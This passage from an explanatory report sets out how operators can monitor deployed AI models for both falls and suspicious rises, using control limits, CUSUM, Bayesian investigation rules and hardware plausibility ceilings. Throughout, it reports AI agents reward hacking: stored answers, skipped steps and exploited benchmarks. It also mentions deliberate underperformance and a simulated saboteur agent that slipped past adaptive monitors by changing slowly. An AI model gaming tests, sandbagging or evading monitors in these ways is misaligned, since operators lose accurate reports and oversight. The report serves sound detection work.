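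Ordinary use can reveal a change that is hard to express as a score. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz describes a step change in June, when Fable 5 could help with work that had not been worth bringing to earlier models. This is one person's impression. It also came after release, which is a problem if the new ability is dangerous.

AISI's results strengthen the objection. With a limit of 20 million tokens, an evaluator would have recorded complete failure on the 20-hour attack for every model tested, including those that could finish it with a higher limit. The failures would not have indicated how close each model was to succeeding. A test may also miss an ability because it depends on a tool nobody has built yet or because the model deliberately underperforms.

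These are strong reasons not to treat a passed test as proof of safety, but weaker reasons to test less, because the same study shows how to find some of what tests with a small budget missed. AISI's trend also showed that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusual, which single scores could not have done. Even tests that reveal only half of all jumps in advance would halve the number of surprises, as long as staff don't relax other precautions because of them.

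Repeating the tests after release also helps developers find gains sooner. Suppose a developer tests only new models and releases one every six months. If new tools and software bring gains at random times between releases, a gain goes undetected for three months on average. With monthly tests, the average is about two weeks. The tests cost money and some will find nothing, but a developer can run a small set each month and save the most expensive ones for when a score exceeds the forecast.

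### Companies that deploy another firm's model

Many businesses use a model that another company runs and updates. If a business requests the newest version instead of a fixed one, that company can replace the model without any change to the business's software. The business sees only the results, so its alert for unusually good results may be the first sign that the model has changed.

A developer can also change what a model will do without telling its users. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison points to a passage in the 319-page report that accompanied Fable 5. Anthropic had made the model less effective at helping to develop advanced language models, and users could not see when this happened. Anthropic later brought those limits into line with the model's other safeguards. To an affected customer, the original limits would have looked like poor performance,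 and lifting them would have looked like a jump in capability.

The developer's risk tests may be equally hard to see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on evidence that was not public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that outsiders cannot see what happens inside AI laboratories, and says the company plans to give several groups of independent evaluators access to its systems. Those evaluators could verify the developer's claims about a model, but they would not test each customer's product.

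That leaves a gap in responsibility. The developer tests its model with the tools it knows about, but a customer may then connect the model to a company's email, payment system and servers. The combined system can do things that neither company has assessed. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a business that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on the duties of its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A customer that only connects the model to a payment system does no further training, so it would not normally take on those duties.

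## How to set thresholds on both sides

To notice surprising rises, whether from a fault or a supplier's new model, a company needs alerts above the baseline as well as below it. Each added alert will sometimes fire by chance, so the first step is to decide how many false alarms the staff can handle.

### How many false alarms a second limit adds

A normally distributed metric falls more than three standard deviations below its baseline by chance in 0.135% of checks. Adding a second limit three standard deviations above the baseline doubles the false alarm rate to 0.27%, or an average of one in 370 checks, the figure in SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*. A single metric checked weekly would produce a false alarm about once every seven years.

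Large dashboards produce false alarms much more often. If staff check 50 independent metrics every day, and each lower limit has a 0.00135 chance of a false alarm per check, the lower limits alone produce 50 × 0.00135 = 0.0675 false alarms a day, or one about every 15 days. Adding upper limits shortens the interval to about 7 days. Real metrics often move together, which clusters the false alarms without changing their average number.

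An operator who can't accept more false alarms can move the limits outwards. Two equal limits at 3.2 standard deviations keep the total at 0.135%, but they weaken the alert on bad results. Unequal limits weaken it much less:

| Lower and upper limit, in standard deviations | False alarms per check | Chance of catching a fall of three standard deviations in one check | Chance of catching an equal rise |
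|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and none | 0.135% | 50% | None |
| 3 and 3 | 0.27% | 50% | 50% |
| 3.2 and 3.2 | 0.135% | 42% | 42% |
| 3.06 and 3.5 | 0.135% | 48% | 31% |

The last row suits metrics where missing a fall does more damage than missing a rise. The coding assistant has a baseline of 80% and a standard error of 2 points, so its limits would be 73.9% and 87%. The 93% week is still far above the upper limit.

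Setting either threshold requires knowing the metric's normal spread. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that a deployed model's interactions are not independent, because users react to earlier answers and tools feed results back into later ones. Suppose the assistant's 400 tasks come from 40 customers with 10 tasks each, and results for the same customer have a correlation of 0.2. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large as it would be for independent tasks, and the true standard error is 3.3 points. A limit 6 points below the baseline is only 1.8 standard errors away, so results will cross it by chance about twice a year. An operator can avoid underestimating the spread by calculating it from actual weekly results during a normal period.

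An AI agent's results can also vary a great deal between identical runs. In *HPCAgent-Bench*, a benchmark for agents that make programs run faster, Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026) repeated the same tasks 20 times with the same agent. On one task, the resulting programs ranged from half as fast as the original to 100 times as fast. Someone who ran that agent once before an update and once after could easily mistake luck for a huge improvement.

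Very large samples cause the opposite difficulty. With 40,000 tasks a week, the assistant's standard error would be 0.2 points, and a rise of 0.7 points would trigger an alert although nobody cares about it. A minimum size solves this. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose testing whether a clinical model's performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ:

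M₀ − M₁ > τ,

where M₀ is performance before deployment and M₁ is performance now. Their performance test ignores rises, although their test for changes in the patient data looks for any difference. A second test, M₁ − M₀ > τ′, would cover rises, and τ′ could be larger than τ.

### Detecting slow drift

Limits on single weeks are poor at detecting small, lasting changes. If the assistant's true pass rate rises to 82%, one standard error above the baseline, limits at three standard errors take 44 weeks on average to produce an alert. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is much faster because it adds up small deviations across weeks. Gribbin (1989), in *Analysis of the Distribution Properties of Cost Variances*, traces the method to a 1954 article by the statistician E. S. Page.

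Let y be this week's deviation from the baseline, measured in standard errors. The operator keeps two running totals, both starting at zero:

high sum = max(0, last week's high sum + y − k)

low sum = max(0, last week's low sum − y − k)

An alert fires when either sum exceeds a limit h. The allowance k stops ordinary variation from accumulating, and is usually half the shift the operator wants to detect. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a steady pass rate of 82% adds 0.5 to the high sum every week. The sum reaches 5.0 in week 10 and 5.5 in week 11, when the alert fires.

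Real weeks vary around the true rate, so the delay does too. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives averages for both methods with alerts in both directions, shown here for the coding assistant:

| True pass rate | Weeks until an alert, limits at three standard errors | Weeks until an alert, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (no change) | 370 | 465 |
| 81% | 155 | 38 |
| 82% | 44 | 10 |
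| 84% | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 86% | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM is slightly slower for large shifts, so many quality engineers run both charts together. It also helps an investigator estimate the new pass rate and when the change began. In the example, the high sum has been above zero for 11 weeks, which points to an event about 11 weeks ago. The estimate of the new rate is

80 + 2 × (0.5 + 5.5 / 11) = 82%.

The two sums can have different limits for the same reason that the weekly limits can differ. SAS, a statistics software company, lists three ways to choose h and k: from the average time between alerts, from error probabilities, or from costs.

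### Deciding whether to investigate

Costs also determine whether an alert is worth investigating. At first, firms mostly judged a cost variance by its size or by a manager's experience, according to 李's Japanese history of the subject, *原価差異調査決定問題をめぐるパラダイムの変遷*. Control charts improved on this, but *Rules for Investigating Cost Variances* notes that they do not explicitly account for the cost of an investigation or the value of a correction.

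Bierman, Fouraker and Jaedicke had proposed a rule in 1961 that does. Investigate if

probability of a fault × loss avoided by correcting it > cost of investigating.

If an investigation costs $2,000 and correcting a fault avoids a loss of $20,000, the probability has to be above 10%.

According to Gribbin, Dyckman criticised the rule in 1969 for ignoring what experienced managers already know about how often processes go wrong. Bayes' theorem combines that knowledge with the new result. Suppose that in any week there is a 1% chance that the coding assistant has really improved and a 0.5% chance that a fault (broken tests or cheating) has appeared. These figures and those below are illustrative, except for the 0.135% probability that chance alone produces a large rise, meaning one of at least three standard errors.

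| Cause | Chance in any week | Chance of a large rise from this cause | Both together | Probability after a large rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | 1% | 50% | 0.500% | 48% |
| Fault | 0.5% | 80% | 0.400% | 39% |
| Neither | 98.5% | 0.135% | 0.133% | 13% |

The last column divides each joint probability by their total, 1.033%. The large rise increases the probability of a fault from 0.5% to 39%, so an investigation is worth about $7,700, more than its $2,000 cost. In an average week, it would be worth only $100.

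The 1961 rule counts only faults. Confirming a real improvement has value too. If that is worth $3,000, the 48% adds about $1,450.

Prior probabilities change with events. In the week of a new release, the chance of a real improvement might be 20% and the chance of a fault 5%, because engineers often update the tests at the same time. The same calculation then gives a 28% probability of a fault. A second high week practically rules out chance, but it doesn't help distinguish a fault from a real improvement if both are equally likely to persist. The probability of a fault is then still about 44%.

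Few operators know these probabilities well, and they may not need to. Gribbin describes a 1976 simulation in which Magee compared seven rules for investigating cost variances. Apart from a benchmark with perfect knowledge, an elaborate rule that planned several periods ahead did best, but it was not much better than investigating any cost more than two standard deviations above the standard. This suggests that rough probabilities are enough to set a sensible limit, though the finding may not extend to AI metrics with several kinds of good result, because the simulated process had only two states, in control and out of control.

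### Scores that no honest solution could reach

Some scores are too high to be real, whatever the baseline. A plausibility ceiling is a score that no legitimate solution could exceed because of limits set by physics, logic or errors in the answer key.

Run times have a physical limit. A program cannot finish before the chip has moved the necessary data and done the necessary arithmetic, so

minimum time = the larger of (data moved / memory bandwidth) and (operations / peak operations per second).

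NVIDIA's *A100 Datasheet* (2021) lists a memory bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second for the 80 GB version of the chip. Moving 4 gigabytes therefore takes at least 2 milliseconds. If an agent's program has to move that much data and reports a time of 0.1 milliseconds, the reported time is false, even if there are no past results to compare it with.

The calculation must allow for every legitimate way to reduce the work. If a program may store its numbers in half as many bits, it has to move only 2 gigabytes, and the minimum time drops to 1 millisecond. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) built software that derives such limits automatically for 235 programming problems. On their scale, 0.5 means a program matches a reference solution and 1 means it reaches the hardware limit. They flagged 14.5% of the agents' submissions for reward hacking.

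A large speed-up is weaker evidence of a false gain than an impossible run time is, because the original program may have been very slow. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports apparent speed-ups of more than 1,000 times in early runs, which came from exploiting the benchmark. A lower limit on run time can separate a false gain like this from a real one, provided the false run time is impossibly short.

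Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, found that most cheating programs were too slow to cross the hardware limit, so a threshold set there would miss them. Some skipped a required step, and others returned a stored answer. They also had a language model read each program alongside a description of what it should do. In one set-up, the average speed-up was 2.85 times with all the checks and 5.34 times without them.

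Ceilings can also come from logic. If reviewers find 25 wrong answers in the key to a 500-question test, a model that always answers correctly will score 95%, and a score of 99% suggests that the model has seen the key. An operator can also plant tasks that have no honest solution, like those in Vaid's experiments, and read the transcript if a model passes even one.

### A dashboard for the coding assistant

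The table applies these methods to the coding assistant, using invented baselines. For metrics with a good and a bad direction, the limit is usually 3.06 standard deviations from the baseline on the bad side and 3.5 on the good side.

| Metric and purpose | Baseline | Alert on a bad result | Alert on a good result | First check | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on 400 tasks a week, for product quality | 80% | Below 73.9%, or low sum above 5 | Above 87%, or high sum above 5 | Count the scored tasks | Evaluation engineer |
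| Number of tasks scored, for missing data | 400 | Any other number | None | Find the missing tasks | Evaluation engineer |
| Share of simple requests, for changes in the task mix | 50% | Below 42.5% | Above 57.5% | List the new customers | Product analyst |
| Complaints per week, for customer satisfaction | 64 | Above 88 | Below 36 | Submit a test complaint | Support manager |
| Unauthorised file deletions in 250 reviewed tasks a month, for harm | 2.5 | 9 or more | None for two months running | Show the reviewers some known deletions | Safety lead |
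| Simulated break-ins completed, out of 100 a month, for security risk | 30% | Above 44% | Below 14% | Confirm that the simulated network is running | Risk lead |
| Passes on 10 impossible tasks a week, for cheating | 0 | 1 or more | None | Read the transcript | Evaluation engineer |
| Run time of each program the assistant speeds up, for plausibility | Varies | Slower than the original | Faster than the hardware minimum | Run it again on new inputs | Performance engineer |

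The share of simple requests is neither good nor bad in itself, so its limits are equally far from the baseline. "Bad" in that row only means the pass rate is likely to fall.

Deletions are too rare for an ordinary limit on the good side, because three standard deviations below the average of 2.5 is a negative number. The alert instead fires after two months in a row with no deletions, which rarely happens by chance. A higher success rate counts as bad on the break-in metric because it measures risk.

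Every row has one owner, who must record a cause or hand the investigation to a named colleague.

If the tasks are independent and the spreads are right, this dashboard will raise a false alarm about once every two years. Correlated tasks would make false alarms more frequent. So would adding a row for each programming language, although the operator needs those rows to catch deviations that cancel out in the total. Feng and colleagues note that anyone who monitors several groups of patients must correct for testing many things at once. Here, that would mean slightly widening the limits for each language.

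### The order of the checks

*The value of multiple testing in cost variance investigation* (1993) shows that the best investigation generally uses more than one test, and sometimes all of those available. For an AI model, it makes sense to start with quick checks that could explain the whole rise and leave the ones that take the most work until last. That order would be the data and grader, the task mix, the transcripts, a retest on new tasks, and finally a reassessment of the model's capabilities.

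An engineer can check the data and the grader (the software that scores each task) within an hour. The engineer first counts the scored tasks, because leaving out those that timed out can raise the score from 80% to 93%. If all 400 tasks are there, the engineer gives the grader some programs known to be broken and sees whether it rejects them.

Next, the engineer checks the task mix by calculating separate pass rates for simple and hard requests and weighting them in their normal proportions. If this lowers the pass rate from 93% to 84%, the easier mix explains 9 points of the increase and leaves 4 unexplained.

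Transcripts, the records of what the model did on each task, show whether it passed honestly. If the whole rise from 80% to 93% came from cheating on tasks the model would otherwise have failed, about 14% of the passes involve cheating. A reader who can recognise cheating then has only a 1% chance of finding none in 30 randomly chosen passes. Language models can do some of this reading. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes an audit in which two models read every winning program that beat the reference speed and passed hidden tests, then classified it as legitimate, one of several kinds of cheat, or uncertain.

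If these checks don't explain the rise, the operator retests the assistant on tasks it could not have seen. On 200 such tasks, an assistant whose true success rate is 80% would score above 87% less than 1% of the time. The new tasks might be easier, so the operator should also run the previous version of the assistant on them, if it is still available.

A retest can also show how much of a gain is real. When Budanaz and colleagues relaxed their safeguards and used fixed inputs, one program appeared to run 5,309 times as fast as the original because it had stored an earlier result. On new inputs, it was still 20 times as fast.

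New inputs from the same source may not be enough. In another task, a program had to search a long list for a match. Agents could read the code that generated the practice inputs, which always placed the match in the same part of the list. Twelve submitted programs searched that part first. They gave the right answer on every input this code could produce, but failed on the hidden inputs, which also contained an earlier match. An operator should have someone else write the held-out tasks or take them from a different source.

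In the last step, the risk lead reassesses what the model can do by rerunning the break-in test and any others that the new skill might affect. If the alert comes from the break-in metric, this step should not wait for the others. The risk lead can restrict the model's access first and check the grader afterwards, because a false alarm causes a day's inconvenience, while a real gain could help an attacker.

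Most good results need no urgent response. But until the owner has recorded a cause, the company should not make decisions based on the score, such as extending the release to more customers, paying a bonus for the result or letting other agents copy the successful work.

### When to change the baseline

After a lasting change, the old baseline will keep triggering alerts. Automatic updating stops them, but it can hide a slow fault.

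*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) describes a simulation in which five AI agents exchanged answers to 50 questions, 10 of which had correct answers that changed over time. A chart of the group's behaviour with fixed limits produced repeated false alarms as the agents kept learning. Limits based on the latest 200 steps followed the changes and avoided most of these alarms. The researchers then made one agent sabotage the group by giving useless answers. The moving limits caught the agent when it switched over 10 steps, but when it switched over 800 steps they moved with it and missed the change, even though the other agents' accuracy declined and stayed lower.

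This was a small simulation with an artificial saboteur, but arithmetic shows the same effect for the coding assistant. Suppose a growing fault in the grader adds half a percentage point to the pass rate every week. If the baseline is the average of the previous eight weeks, the current rate is always about 2.25 points above it, which is too little to trigger an alert even after 26 weeks, when the rate is 93%. With a fixed baseline of 80%, the CUSUM would fire in week 8, when the rate reached 84%.

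Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off. An investigation is a way round it, since it adds information that the chart lacks. The operator should therefore keep the baseline fixed until somebody has found the cause of a change, then act according to that cause:

- After a real improvement, set a new baseline from held-out results.
- After a measurement fault or cheating, repair the test, rescore the affected weeks and keep the old baseline.
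- After a change in the task mix, keep the pass rate for each kind of task and recalculate the total.
- If the old baseline was wrong, correct it from the date when it became wrong.

The limits have to be recalculated when the baseline changes. With a baseline of 93%, the upper limit is about 97.5%, which is so close to 100% that the operator will soon need harder tasks. Detection matters most just after a repair, because the repair may not have worked. The CUSUM can then start at 2.5, halfway to its limit, instead of at zero. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard error from 10.4 checks to 6.4, while the average interval between false alarms falls only from 465 checks to 430.

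### Alert fatigue, penalties and results just under the limit

The most practical objection is that staff who already ignore some alerts will ignore more if the dashboard adds new ones. This is a good reason to start with a few important metrics, but a weaker reason to have no upper limits, because a well-set limit rarely fires by chance. In the Bayesian example, 87% of large rises had a real cause. Budanaz and colleagues sent only 54 of 10,633 graded submissions to manual inspection, which would take 18 hours at 20 minutes each.

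Alerts on good results can go to a list that the owner reads the next working day, and alerts on serious drops can interrupt someone immediately. During an investigation, the monitoring system should suppress repeats of the same alert but still send alerts on any drop.

Another objection is that engineers will see an investigation as a punishment for doing well. They might then delay an improvement or release it in small pieces. It helps to credit confirmed gains in full, as in the economic models, and to set a deadline for the investigation. If the operator promises an answer within five working days, a team knows it won't have to wait months for its bonus.

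Teams can also predict a gain before a release. If they expect the pass rate to rise to 88% and it does, the owner needs to run only the quick checks on the data, the grader and the task mix. A rise to 93% would call for the full investigation. Teams could inflate their forecasts to avoid checks, so the operator should accept only forecasts based on held-out tests.

A supplier that knows the upper limit may try to keep its results just below it. If it could control the score exactly, staying at 86% would avoid a weekly limit of 87% but trigger the CUSUM alert in the third week. A score of 86% is three standard errors above the baseline, so after an allowance of 0.5 it adds 2.5 to the high sum each week. The highest steady score that never accumulates is 81%, so a supplier could hide a rise of at most about one point indefinitely. This protection disappears if the baseline updates itself,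 because the supplier can then raise the score slowly.

### Random review of ordinary results

No threshold on the total will catch a fault that leaves the total looking normal. For example, a model may try to cheat and fail, as METR found when it read runs with ordinary scores, or a false gain may cancel a real decline.

Operators therefore also need to review some ordinary results at random. Suppose the coding assistant cheats on 1% of its tasks, all of which it would otherwise have failed. The pass rate rises from 80% to 81%, which is exactly the allowance, so the CUSUM is very slow to react. If an engineer reads 10 randomly chosen transcripts each week, the chance of finding at least one cheat within 26 weeks is

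1 − 0.99^260 ≈ 93%.

Engineers have to choose transcripts at random, because if they pick ones that look interesting, they will mostly find the kinds of fault they already expect. The operator should also slip in a few transcripts with known cheating to measure how many the readers miss. If the readers recognise only half, the chance of finding a case within 26 weeks drops to about 73%.

After a year of random review, the operator knows roughly how often ordinary weeks contain a fault and can replace the invented 0.5% in the Bayesian calculation with an estimate. If reviewers keep finding faults that the alerts missed, the limits are too wide or the dashboard lacks a metric. If they find almost none, the operator can read fewer transcripts and spend the time on the alerts.
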